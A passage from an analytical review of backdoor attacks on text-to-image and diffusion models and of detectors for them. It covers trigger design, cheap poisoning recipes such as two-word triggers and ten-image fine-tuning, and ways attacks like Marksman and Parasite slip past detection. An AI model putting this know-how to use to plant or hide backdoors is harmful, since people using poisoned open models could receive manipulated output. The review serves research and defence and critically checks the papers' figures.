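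Some of the figures look wrong. EvilEdit's results are identical on LAION, COCO and ImageNet. The attack needs no training data, so the edited model could be the same each time, but three sets of test prompts should not give identical scores. The clean model's FID does change between datasets.

The automatic measure also has a problem. It counts a picture as correct if its CLIP similarity to the prompt is above the 25th percentile for clean pictures, so about 75% of clean pictures should pass. But the paper reports 95.9% for the clean model on LAION. Either the threshold came from a different set of pictures or the description is inaccurate.

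The human scores are also imprecise, since one person judged each picture and there were only 100 pictures per model. With 500 pairs, 100 pictures can cover at most a fifth of the backdoors. A success rate of around 65% from 100 pictures has a margin of error of about nine points, so Rickrolling's unsteady decline (74%, 60%, 66% and 63% as the number of pairs rises) may be partly chance. EvilEdit's fall from 78% to 26% is too large to be explained by chance.

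Hydra's ImageNet results don't show interference growing as backdoors are added. The share of correct ordinary pictures rose from 62.5% with 50 pairs to 91.6% with 500. Adding backdoors should not improve a model's ordinary output, so something else must have changed between these tests. The LAION results support the claim that Hydra handles many targets better than the older methods do, but they don't reliably measure the effect of each extra target.

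### Capacity and the direction of the trigger

If the trigger, source concept and target are each one token from a vocabulary of about 49,000, a concept swap takes about 47 bits to store. Five hundred swaps take about 23,400 bits, slightly less than one 32-by-32 colour picture. The swaps were still much harder for most methods to plant, so a shortage of space in the weights is a poor explanation for the difficulty. Hydra's results also suggest that space is not the limit, since its success rate fell from 98.8% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 96.6% on the larger SDXL and 94.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

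The theory of backdoors uses a different idea of capacity. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) studies classifiers with two labels. It defines a problem's memorisation capacity as the largest number k of separate sets of unusual inputs such that, however each set is labelled, some classifier in the family gives those labels and still classifies ordinary data correctly. Each set can serve as the inputs for one backdoor, so a capacity of k allows k backdoors.

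Suppose a linear classifier's inputs have d dimensions, but ordinary data vary in only s of them. The weights in the other d − s directions don't affect ordinary data, so an attacker can set each one freely and use that direction as a trigger. With 1,000 dimensions and ordinary data in 100 of them, there is room for at least 900 backdoors. Manoj and Blum also prove that the number of poisoned examples needed in this setting doesn't grow with the amount of clean data. This matches the later finding that about 250 documents can backdoor language models of very different sizes.

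Their theory can't predict whether a shoe is a harder target than a box, because the target is always one of two labels. It helps explain why the choice of triggers matters so much for Hydra. A backdoor is easy to add where ordinary inputs leave a direction unused, and two backdoors interfere with each other when their triggers share a direction.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, worked out how the trigger's direction and size affect success. In their basic setting, the attacker shifts a share ρ of the training inputs by a fixed vector η, the trigger, and relabels them. Provided the trigger is long enough relative to the distance between the two classes, they prove that

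error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C·(h/ρ)^a

R is the model's error on the poisoned training mixture, and C and a are constants that depend on how the error is measured. The bound for clean inputs has 1−ρ in place of ρ. The bound for triggered inputs multiplies R by 20 at a poison rate of 5% and by 5 at a poison rate of 20%.

The quantity h measures how much ordinary data the trigger could be confused with. It is the share of ordinary inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the centre of their class, measured along the trigger's direction. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of one, h is 32% for a trigger of length 4 and 0.3% for one of length 12. The attack therefore benefits from a longer trigger, or from one in a direction where ordinary data vary little. If the data don't vary at all in that direction, even a tiny trigger will work with enough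 training data.

Wang and colleagues extend this last result to generative models, with a theorem that places no condition on the target. The target's complexity can still matter, because they define success by how fast the error shrinks as the training set grows. An attack whose target needs ten times as many examples can therefore count as equally successful. Their analysis for classifiers also assumes that the poisoned mixture is about as easy to learn as the clean data. A sufficiently hard target could break that assumption, and the difficulty would then appear in R.

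Wang and colleagues use an easy target in their experiment with a diffusion model, which generates handwritten digits by class. The attack adds an eleventh class consisting of 7s with a small square in the corner. The model could already draw 7s, so it only had to learn the square. They report an MSE below 0.01 between the generated images and their targets, but two good 7s can differ at many pixels, so the figure depends on which images they compared.

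The theorem's condition doesn't hold for BadDiffusion, where the input is random noise that varies equally in every direction. No direction is unused or better than another, which leaves the trigger's size as the main factor. BadDiffusion's results agree with this for the grey box trigger but not for the stop sign. At a 5% poison rate with the hat as the target, Chou and colleagues found an MSE of 0.160 for a box 14 pixels wide and 0.013 for one 18 pixels wide. The larger box also reduced the error at least fourfold for each of the other four targets, which was more than any change of target did at that poison rate. Enlarging the stop sign by the same amount slightly increased the error for the hat and reduced it only modestly for the other four targets.

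## How the trigger reaches the model

The success rates reported so far are for inputs that already contain the trigger. Outside an experiment, someone has to put it there. This could be the attacker, who types or uploads it, or a victim who includes it unknowingly.

An attacker who uses an image generator directly usually gains little from a backdoor, because the image goes back to the attacker, who could have made it another way. The backdoor is more useful when it unlocks output the model would otherwise refuse to produce. To harm other people, the attacker generally needs a victim to supply the trigger, and only some kinds of trigger allow that.

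| Trigger | How an attacker could insert it | How a victim could set it off | Can the target be chosen after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern in the starting noise | By controlling the sampler | By chance, if the pattern is small | Not if chance sets it off |
| Pattern in an uploaded image | By uploading it | By uploading a picture the attacker prepared | Yes |
| Rare character | By typing it | By pasting text the attacker wrote | Only from targets stored in the weights |
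| Ordinary phrase | By typing it | By typing it in normal use | No, because the victim picks the words |

Uploaded images give an attacker the most freedom. With an attack like Parasite, the attacker could put a prepared photo on a website and wait for someone to download it and edit it with the backdoored model. A faint pattern in the photo would carry a target chosen long after training, though resizing or compression might destroy the pattern. With a language model, a document written by the attacker could carry the trigger and target.

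Rare characters are harder to get into a victim's prompt. *On the Fairness, Diversity and Reliability of Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) tested one backdoor triggered by "ô" and another triggered by an invisible zero-width space. Few people would type either of these, or Rickrolling's look-alike letters, in an English prompt, but zero-width spaces and look-alike letters can be pasted in with copied text. A simple character filter can catch all of these triggers.

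### The objection to noise triggers

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEMPO-Diffusion* that attacks with noise triggers have "little practical value", even at success rates near 100%, because an attacker can't set the starting noise on a victim's machine. This is a strong objection to BadDiffusion's scenario, in which the victim runs the model privately. TrojDiff requires the attacker to replace the victim's sampler, but an attacker who could do that wouldn't need a backdoor to make the sampler output any picture they chose.

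A large trigger appears by chance too rarely to wait for. Ordinary noise would shift the average of the earlier 14-by-14 patch by 0.4 only about once in 10²² samples.

A smaller trigger is much easier to match by accident. A 4-by-4 patch in three colours has 48 values, so the same shift moves its average by only 2.8 standard deviations. About 8% of ordinary noise samples then lie closer to the triggered average than to zero, compared with 0.3% for an 8-by-8 patch. Aiken and colleagues don't give this calculation, but their results follow the same pattern. On German traffic signs, ordinary noise activated the backdoor in about 15% of runs when the trigger was 4-by-4 and about 1% when it was 8-by-8.

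### A backdoor that contaminates training data

TEMPO-Diffusion makes use of these accidents. In its scenario, a company downloads a diffusion model that generates images of a requested class, and uses the images to train a classifier. When the company requests one class, the victim class, some of the images come out altered. Training on them gives the classifier a backdoor, which the attacker can trigger by putting a mark on a real object, as Gu and colleagues did with their Post-it.

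To confine the backdoor to one class, Aiken and colleagues also train the model on examples that pair the noise trigger with other classes and keep the normal picture as the target. They insert the trigger only during a window of the noising process, between steps 250 and 750 of 1,000 in the main experiments. Generation runs backwards from step 1,000, so it starts normally and the backdoor takes effect partway through. The attack mostly failed when the window covered only the last 500 steps of generation, probably because the picture's main content is already settled by then.

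The mark in the altered pictures was a magenta square, which a program could easily count. Aiken and colleagues tested three versions of the attack:

- one-to-one: a request for the victim class sometimes returns one other class, with the square
- same-class: the picture shows the right class, with the square
- all-to-one: the picture can show any class, with the square

They then trained classifiers entirely on generated pictures. In the table, GTSRB is the set of German signs and CALISA is a new set of US and Canadian signs. In each pair of numbers, the first is the result for the standard sampler and the second is for DDIM.

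| Dataset and attack | Victim-class pictures altered | Classifier's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one | 28.5% / 18.0% | 90.6% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, same-class | 8.8% / 10.2% | 96.5% / 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one | 15.0% / 11.7% | 95.0% / 69.4% |
| GTSRB, one-to-one | 22.3% / 21.9% | 80.3% / 98.5% |
| GTSRB, same-class | 11.5% / 10.9% | 28.4% / 17.6% |
| GTSRB, all-to-one | 6.2% / 7.8% | 98.5% / 79.0% |
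| CALISA, one-to-one | 2.7% / 3.9% | 100% / 53.8% |
| CALISA, same-class | 11.7% / 13.3% | 64.4% / 28.6% |
| CALISA, all-to-one | 18.4% / 14.8% | 86.9% / 96.5% |

Classifiers trained on clean generated pictures gave the attacker's label at most 11.6% of the time. The backdoor lowered accuracy on unmarked pictures by less than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2.5 points on the road signs.

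A backdoor can work with very little contaminated training data. The CALISA classifier trained on 1,000 pictures per class, so altering 2.7% of one class means altering about 27 pictures among 40,000. But the DDIM version had more altered pictures and a much lower success rate, so individual results in this table may not be reliable.

Aiken and colleagues say the attacker determines the alteration rate, but their experiments suggest only rough control, since the same trigger size and window gave rates from 2.7% to 28.5%. The one-to-one attack fell short of its aim because the square also made the classifier mislabel other classes. They conclude that it is "not yet suitable" for such precise targeting.

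A user might also notice the altered pictures. At a rate of 18%, someone who looks at 20 pictures of the victim class has a 98% chance of seeing at least one magenta square, and at 2.7% the chance is 42%. A fainter mark would be harder to spot, but the paper doesn't test one. The same-class attack would be the least suspicious, because its labels are correct, but it was the weakest on road signs.

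### Ordinary words that change a detail

The other way to deliver a trigger is to choose one that victims will type themselves. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used "burger", "coffee" and "drink" as triggers to produce images of McDonald's, Starbucks and Coca-Cola, and chose those words because people would use them in prompts.

*Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of common words as the trigger. When a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", for example, the model draws a bald president in a red tie. The picture still matches the prompt because the user didn't mention hair or ties.

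In an earlier version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024), the researchers used GPT-4 to write prompts that included the trigger words and the unwanted detail, and Midjourney, a commercial image generator, to turn the prompts into images. They then deleted the detail from the captions and kept only pairs that passed a standard check of how well image and caption match. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 400 of these pairs, plus 400 normal pairs for each trigger word on its own, so that a single trigger word would not produce the detail.

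With one fixed prompt per attack, an average of 94% of the pictures contained the detail. A harder test used 300 varied prompts and 20 pictures for each:

| Trigger words | Target detail | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% |
| president, writing | yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% |
| Chinese, eating | old person | 43.9% | 68.8% |
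| professor, cinematic | woman | 8.6% | 68.5% |
| doctor, reading | dark-skinned person | 18.2% | 80.8% |
| Einstein, writing | top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% |

According to the 2024 abstract, the attack makes the chosen details four to eight times as common, but here the increase ranges from 1.6 to 8 times. The pictures matched their prompts about as well as a clean model's, which supports the claim that users would have trouble noticing the attack. Naseh and colleagues count a rate below 100% as an advantage because a detail that appears every time is easier to notice.

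The attack is cheap. Midjourney charges 2 to 3 cents per request, and about 80% of the pictures pass the check, so 400 usable pictures cost $10 to $15. GPT-4 added $2.80 in the earlier version, while the published abstract gives a total of $10 to $15. These figures exclude fine-tuning, which an attacker who only plants data doesn't pay for. To imitate that attacker, the researchers mixed the poisoned pictures into training sets of up to 200,000. The details still appeared at well above the clean rate, though collections scraped from the web can contain hundreds of millions of pictures.

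Victims may rarely type a two-word trigger, even if both words are common. Naseh and colleagues wanted real test prompts containing both words, but found too few in two collections with millions of prompts and pictures, so they had GPT-4 write them all. The backdoor partly makes up for this because one trigger word can have an effect without the other. "Professor" alone raised the share of women from 15% to 60%, so that attack would affect far more users than its two-word trigger suggests.

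*AutoDebias* (2025), a paper on removing bias, used the same method to build 17 poisoned models for its tests. Some of the target outputs were also commercial, such as people wearing Nike T-shirts.

### An attack with ten poisoned images

In *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) try to replace the whole picture when a prompt contains an ordinary word. Their triggers are "hand", "rider" and "cat", in prompts such as "an image of a banana and a hand".

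A common word already has a strong meaning for the model, so linking it to an unrelated picture normally takes a lot of training. Dai and colleagues first adjust the target picture I by a faint pattern δ that makes it match the triggered prompt better according to CLIP:

maximise CLIPScore(I + δ, prompt with trigger), with no value of δ larger than 0.1

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and a prompt's. Adjusting the target picture raised its score with the prompt from about 0.2 to between 0.67 and 0.83, compared with 0.31 to 0.34 for genuine pairs of pictures and prompts. Fine-tuning the model on ten adjusted copies of the target and three clean pictures then took 3 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20 minutes for FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters, on one high-end graphics card. Preparing the copies took another 45 minutes.

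They tested three kinds of target on three models. The ranges cover nine combinations of model and trigger:

| Target | Adjusted copies | Unadjusted copies |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed painting | 100% | 30–100% |
| Chessboard | 70–100% | 0–80% |
| Plain yellow | 40–70% | 0% |

Dai and colleagues report success above 90% in their abstract, which is true of the paintings, but the average over all 27 combinations is 81%. Each rate comes from only ten pictures. The test is lenient, because a picture passes if it is closer to the target than to the picture a clean model makes from the prompt without the trigger. They acknowledge that their models don't copy the targets exactly.

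They conclude that detailed targets are easier to plant than plain ones, which agrees with some of BadDiffusion's results. But the paintings also showed fruit, vehicles or mammals, which the models had already learned, so the paintings differed from the plain yellow image in subject as well as detail.

Dai and colleagues' attack uses only ten poisoned samples, which mainly shows that it is convenient. They criticise an earlier attack for needing a poison rate of 5%, which is hard to reach in a huge dataset, but ten of their own thirteen training pictures are poisoned, a rate of 77%. Training also lasted up to 1,000 epochs, so each poisoned picture could be used a thousand times. An attacker who publishes weights can arrange these conditions, but planting ten pictures on the web would not be enough.

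Victims would easily set off this backdoor. With the paintings as targets, the trigger word usually worked alone, and similar words could also activate it, such as "foot" when the trigger was "hand". But someone who asks for a cat and gets a yellow rectangle will soon suspect the model. An attacker who wants a backdoor with a common trigger to go unnoticed probably has to settle for a modest target, such as the red tie in Naseh and colleagues' attack.

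### A trigger for authorised users

Delivering the trigger is no problem when the person running the model wants it to work. *GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a trigger to protect image-to-image models from theft. It reverses the usual backdoor, so the model works normally only when the input carries a hidden signature and otherwise returns a fixed warning image. The owner keeps the signature generator on a separate server and signs inputs for paying users.

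A fixed signature turned out to be insecure. A thief with the weights can search for a pattern that makes the model work, and the patterns that Qin and colleagues found this way unlocked 98.5% of images for sharpening low-resolution faces, 69.2% for filling in missing parts and nearly 100% for deblurring. They therefore trained a second network k to produce a different signature for each input x:

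signed input = 0.9·x + 0.1·k(x)

The same search then unlocked at most 0.04% of images. With no signature, at most 0.06% of images got through in any test on faces or ImageNet photos. Authorised users get lower-quality images, and the size of the drop varies a lot. For sharpening faces, the FID rose from 12.7 to 16.2 on one model and from 13.4 to 28.6 on another.

Fine-tuning defeats the protection. After 50 steps, each on 256 pairs of images, the stolen model worked without a signature on every input, though its pictures were still poor. Qin and colleagues reply that a thief with those resources might as well train a new model, which they say always gives better results. But by 200 steps the stolen model had a better FID than the new model, 22.5 against 25.2, and was close to the unprotected model's 22.1. The new model was slightly ahead on two measures of accuracy.

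### Would these attacks work outside a laboratory?

*TEMPO-Diffusion*, *GoodDiffusion*, and the papers by Naseh and colleagues and Dai and colleagues all report experiments, and none documents a backdoored image generator harming users in the real world. This is weak evidence of how common such models are, because the papers don't survey published models, and a backdoor that changes only a tie in an image could go unnoticed for a long time.

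*Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation* (2025) points out that many people use open models released by third parties, so a backdoored model can reach users this way. Of the attacks in this section, the two-word trigger seems the most practical. It takes few resources, needs no further access once the model is in use, and produces images that still fit the prompt. Its main weakness is that the attacker cannot control who activates it or when.

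## Detecting a backdoored model or a triggered input

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether it contains a backdoor, while a company running a model may want to know whether a particular input contains a trigger. Both questions are harder to answer for a generator than for a classifier.

A classifier has a short list of possible targets, so a defender can try them all. One family of defences takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier output that label for any image. If one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger. This takes ten searches for CIFAR-10, but a generator has far too many possible target images to try one by one. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, point out that finding the trigger is fairly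 easy if the defender knows the target, but that defenders rarely know it.

Detectors for generative models look for side effects that a backdoor should have regardless of its target, but some of these effects do depend on the target.

### Recovering the trigger from the noise

An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, published the first method for detecting backdoors in diffusion models. The team included the three researchers behind BadDiffusion, and their method looks for the shift that BadDiffusion's training produces. With the trigger r present, a backdoored network answers ε + c_t·r instead of the true noise ε. Averaging its answers over many random draws of ε cancels the noise and leaves c_t·r. At the noisiest step, T, the coefficient c_t is about 0.5. A defender can therefore start with an arbitrary pattern τ and adjust it to minimise

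‖average over ε of M(ε + τ, T) − 0.5·τ‖

where M is the network's output. The formula contains no target image and the search needs no training data, but the defender needs the model's weights to adjust τ by gradient descent.

An and colleagues chose Elijah's factor of 0.5 because it worked. It is right for BadDiffusion, since c_t at the last step of Ho and colleagues' schedule is 1/(1+0.99), or 0.50. It suits other attacks less well, because TrojDiff's network predicts plain noise even when the trigger is present, and VillanDiffusion's version for deterministic samplers doubles the correction. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, instead give BadDiffusion a value of 1 and call 0.5 a compromise between that and TrojDiff's value of 0.

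Once Elijah has a candidate trigger, it generates a batch of images from noise containing that trigger and measures two things. The first is the average distance between pairs of images, which should be small for a backdoored model because it should produce the same target each time. The second is how much neighbouring pixels differ, which tends to be larger for a clean model because unfamiliar noise tends to give messy images. An and colleagues trained a small classifier on these two numbers, using clean models and models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested. Its accuracy was between 98% and 100% on 151 clean and 296 backdoored models, covering BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. A threshold set from clean models alone did about as well.

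### TERD's unified form

Mo and colleagues wanted a search that didn't depend on a guessed factor. They write the noising processes of all three attacks as

x_t = a·x_0 + b·ε + c·r

Here x_0 is the target, and a and b are the ordinary schedules for image and noise, which the defender knows. The attacker chooses c, which must rise from 0 at the start of noising to 1 at the end. In BadDiffusion, for example, c = 1 − √ᾱ_t.

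The network's answer to such an x_t is ε + d·r, where d also depends on the attack and is unknown. Mo and colleagues remove it by comparing two noise samples, ε_1 and ε_2, with the same trial trigger. They minimise

‖[F(x_t(ε_1)) − ε_1] − [F(x_t(ε_2)) − ε_2]‖ − λ·‖r‖

where F is the network and x_t(ε) is the noisy image made with noise ε. With the right trigger, both brackets equal d·r and cancel, whatever d is. The last term rewards larger triggers. Without it, the search could settle on a pattern of zeros, which makes both brackets small even in a clean model.

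The formula for x_t still contains the unknown target, but at the noisiest steps the target has faded to about 0.6% of its strength, so almost any substitute works. The search therefore starts with random noise in place of x_0 and uses only those steps, the last 1%. After 3,000 rounds, it has a rough trigger. It then runs a ten-step sampler from that trigger, uses the resulting picture as its estimate of the target, and refines the trigger for another 1,000 rounds.

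Mo and colleagues decide whether the model has a backdoor by examining the recovered trigger instead of the pictures it produces. They use the KL divergence to measure how far the triggered noise is from ordinary noise. For a pixel shifted by r_i, with the noise variance unchanged, the divergence is r_i²/2. A trigger that covers the whole image raises the average divergence over all pixels, and a patch raises the variance between pixels. In a clean model, the search for a trigger should end with a shift near zero, so both numbers should be low.

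On CIFAR-10, with 100 clean and 120 backdoored models, TERD found every backdoor and raised no false alarms. It did so with both a small detector trained on a single BadDiffusion setting and a threshold based only on clean models. It also made no errors on two datasets of larger face images. (The paper's "true positive rate" refers to clean models, the reverse of the usual meaning.) Recovering a trigger took 11 to 24 minutes on one graphics card, compared with 30 to 54 hours to train a model.

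In the same tests, Elijah found only 52% of the BadDiffusion models. Against TrojDiff it flagged every model, including all the clean ones.

TERD can also check individual inputs by testing whether a noise sample is more likely under the ordinary distribution or under the one centred on the recovered trigger. Mo and colleagues report no errors on 50,000 samples. Large triggers are easy to detect this way. If a 14-by-14 patch shifts its pixels by 0.4, a defender who knows the trigger exactly would misclassify fewer than one sample in a million. With a 4-by-4 patch, the same defender would wrongly flag about 8% of ordinary noise samples because they often resemble triggered ones.

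### PureDiffusion and harder triggers

Elijah uses only the first step of generation. *PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) extends the idea to later steps by calculating how much of the trigger the network's output should contain at each one. For BadDiffusion, this share, λ_t, is the coefficient c_t from the attack's training. It depends only on the noise schedule, so it is the same for every trigger and target. The defender runs the model for up to 50 steps and looks for a pattern whose share of the output matches λ_t at every step.

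If the schedule is unknown, the defender can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the model and measure λ_t from that copy. In practice, this step requires the model's weights because planting a backdoor means training the model. Truong and Le's search also requires the weights because it backpropagates through the model, although they describe the defence as "gray-box" and say it doesn't need the model's parameters.

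Their 2025 version adds a second stage that, like TERD, compares the network's outputs for two noise samples. This stage doesn't use λ_t, which may explain why the method works on TrojDiff. Truong and Le give a positive λ_t for that attack, but TrojDiff's training loss agrees only with zero, the value Mo and colleagues give.

PureDiffusion applies both kinds of test. It flags a model as backdoored if the recovered trigger makes the model's outputs at least five times as similar as usual, or if the trigger is unusually far from ordinary noise.

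Truong and Le compared the three methods on 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. Besides the triggers from the original attack papers, they used harder ones, such as a larger stop sign and two warning signs. Each cell below gives the share of backdoored models found, then the share of clean models wrongly flagged:

| Attack and triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, original | 89% / 53% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
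| TrojDiff, original | 43% / 13% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, original | 12% / 40% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion, harder | 25% / 50% | 12% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| TrojDiff, harder | 16% / 17% | 65% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion, harder | 8% / 32% | 6% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

Elijah and TERD had nearly perfect scores in their own papers and did much worse when someone else chose the triggers. PureDiffusion's scores come from its own designers, so I expect those scores to fall too in an independent test. I would also treat the false-alarm rates with some caution. TERD's rate for VillanDiffusion rose from 4% to 14% with harder triggers, even though a clean model contains no trigger and shouldn't be affected by them.

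### Checking the starting noise

A defender can also test the noise without examining the model. *DisDet* (Sui, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the values of a noise sample into a 50-bin histogram and computes its KL divergence from the histogram of ordinary Gaussian noise. Ordinary samples also differ a little by chance, so *DisDet* flags a sample only if its divergence exceeds the average for clean samples by more than three standard deviations.

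For CIFAR-10, clean noise scored 0.031 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts the threshold at 0.067. Noise with TrojDiff's Hello Kitty trigger scored 0.183, and noise with BadDiffusion's eyeglasses scored 0.269. The gap was wider for CelebA. The test caught all the triggered samples and wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean ones.

TrojDiff's noise is easy to recognise because its random part varies too little. The trigger shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6, which by itself would give a KL divergence of about 0.19, well above the threshold. Sui and colleagues left out patch triggers, which alter only part of the noise, so the 100% detection rate doesn't extend to them.

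The test does not use the target, so it works equally well whether the target is a picture of Mickey Mouse or a whole class of horse images. But it is useful only when someone else supplies the noise.

### Signals inside a text-to-image model

When the trigger is in the prompt, the starting noise is normal and the detector has to look elsewhere. One place is the cross-attention layers, each of which computes

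S = Q·Kᵀ/√d, and then R = softmax(S)·V

Q comes from the image, K and V come from the prompt, and d is the length of the vectors. For each part of the image, the softmax turns the scores in S into weights that add up to one. Each word's weights form a map of where it influences the image. For "a dog on a beach", the map for "dog" should differ from the map for "beach".

T2IShield, a defence from 2024, relies on the observation that a trigger makes the model's attention maps more alike. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, describe its two detectors. The first uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, to measure how much the maps have converged. The second uses covariance matrices to compare their structure in finer detail. Both need access to the model's attention layers.

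*Backdoor Sentinel* uses a different signal, the change in the predicted noise from one step to the next:

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

TNC stands for "temporal noise consistency", and ε̂_t is the noise that the network predicts at step t. The change in this noise between steps follows a steady curve on an ordinary prompt but jumps at certain steps on a triggered one. The researchers attribute these jumps to the backdoor diverting the image from its normal path.

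The detector estimates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the change at each step from 500 clean prompts. It flags a prompt if the change exceeds μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step it checks. With 50 sampling steps, it checks about the first 30. A fixed threshold of three standard deviations above the mean would wrongly flag around 4% of clean prompts if the changes were normally distributed and independent across steps. The researchers therefore let k_t vary from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts differ a lot, to 6, where they hardly differ.

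An auditor needs only a log of the predicted noise and the clean prompts, so a company can have its model checked without handing over the weights. The detector is also quick, averaging about 8 denoising steps per prompt, compared with 50 for T2IShield.

The researchers compared it with three earlier defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides T2IShield, these were UFID, which varies a prompt and checks whether the pictures stay suspiciously similar, and NaviT2I, which measures how strongly each word changes the network's early activity. UFID needs only the finished pictures, while NaviT2I needs the network's internal activity. The table gives the accuracy on clean and triggered prompts together:

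| Detector | BadT2I, one-token trigger | BadT2I, longer trigger | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | DreamBooth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | 51.6% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% |
| T2IShield, covariance | 50.9% | 51.1% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 59.1% | 56.5% |
| UFID | 50.9% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 74.5% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
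| Backdoor Sentinel | 93.8% | 91.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 86.1% |

T2IShield was close to useless against most of these attacks, since guessing would score 50% if half of the prompts contained a trigger. Backdoor Sentinel's average AUROC was 0.908. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one.

These figures combine missed triggers and false alarms, but the difference matters a great deal for a busy service. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 100 false alarms for every triggered prompt. Even DisDet's 0.2% would mean about 20 false alarms.

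Li and colleagues also look at cross-attention, but they disturb it and watch how the model responds. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

R^λ = softmax(λ·S)·V

Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 1 for one part of the picture. The softmax turns these into weights of 73% and 27%. With λ = 2 the weights become 88% and 12%, and with λ = 0.5 they become 62% and 38%. Changing λ usually causes small, smooth shifts in R for clean prompts and larger, less regular ones for triggered prompts.

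The direction of the difference varies between attacks, so a single threshold would not work. SET collects the model's responses to a small set of clean prompts at several values of λ, learns a compact region that contains most of them, and flags any prompt whose responses fall outside it. The defender doesn't need to know the attack but must be able to alter the model's attention while it runs.

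Li and colleagues observed the effect with Rickrolling, VillanDiffusion, BadT2I and IBA, an attack that hides its trigger in natural-sounding sentences. They report that, on average, SET's AUROC was 9.1% higher and its accuracy 6.5% higher than the best earlier method's. The gains were largest for natural-sounding triggers, which weaken the more obvious signals that earlier detectors use.

### Which signals survive when the target varies

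All five detectors in Backdoor Sentinel's comparison detected VillanDiffusion most easily. Its trigger replaces the whole picture with one fixed image, so the outputs are nearly identical and most words in the prompt have no effect. BadT2I and EvilEdit change only part of the picture. The other words in the prompt still shape the rest, so their attention maps remain distinct and the pictures vary. T2IShield and UFID therefore seem to detect how much of the picture the target replaces as much as they detect the backdoor itself.

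Backdoor Sentinel's signal was more reliable, but its accuracy was still only about 75% for EvilEdit and DreamBooth. The DreamBooth backdoor barely disturbed the early denoising steps and had most of its effect later. This may be why NaviT2I, which mainly uses the first step, did little better than chance at detecting it.

For triggers in the starting noise, Truong and Le tested the effect of several targets directly. They planted three targets in each model and ran PureDiffusion's two tests separately:

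| Test | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Similar outputs | 52.5% | 6.8% |
| Recovered trigger | 97.1% | 1.2% |
| Both combined | 97.9% | 1.1% |

Similarity between outputs is a poor signal here because, with three equally common and unrelated targets, only a third of the pairs of outputs would match. The average distance would then fall by about a third, short of the fivefold drop the test requires. The method still detected half the models, perhaps because the recovered trigger often produced one target more than the others.

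The results for the combined test can't be right as described. PureDiffusion flags a model if either test does, so its false-alarm rate must be at least 6.8%, the higher of the two tests' rates, but the paper reports 1.1%. The comparison between the separate tests doesn't have this problem.

Examining the recovered trigger can also miss backdoored models. When the triggers resembled ordinary noise, this test found only 24% of the backdoored models, while the similarity test found 97%. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used has good reason to run both tests.

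In tests by Truong and Le, the success of trigger recovery varied with the target, although in theory it shouldn't, because the shift c·r doesn't contain x_0. They planted the same warning sign as the trigger for two targets, a cat and a hat, and measured how often the recovered trigger produced the right picture. TERD's did so 97% of the time for the cat and never for the hat. Elijah's success rates were 95% and 78%, and PureDiffusion's were 99% and 89%. TERD may be especially sensitive to the target because it uses its own guess at the target to refine the trigger, so a bad guess could misdirect the search. But the tests covered only one trigger and two targets, and the differences could also come from how well each backdoor had been learned.

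### Why Marksman defeated single-target defences

Many classifier defences rely on a contrast between the attacker's target class and the other classes. Marksman removes this contrast because the attacker can make the classifier output any class. Doan and colleagues report that it easily bypassed existing defences designed for a single target class.

A defence that compares labels looks for one whose trigger is unusually small. If the attacker can reach all 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet with similarly faint patterns, no class stands out. Marksman also computes a new pattern for every image, so the defender may have no single pattern to recover.

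Comparing the model with known clean models, as TERD does, would avoid the first problem. This would still be difficult for classifiers, because small adversarial patterns can change a clean model's answer too. Marksman's result is therefore evidence against detectors that look for one odd label, but it is little evidence about detectors that use other signals.

### Parasite's 0% detection rate

Parasite hides the target picture in an image that someone uploads, so its trigger changes with the target. Chen and colleagues tested it against two defences, Elijah and TERD, giving each one 50 poisoned images per type of trigger, along with text descriptions and the resulting target pictures. Both defences had a detection rate of 0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 4.0, for all three kinds of target: a fixed picture of a hat, Chinese characters from the training data, and new Chinese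 characters.

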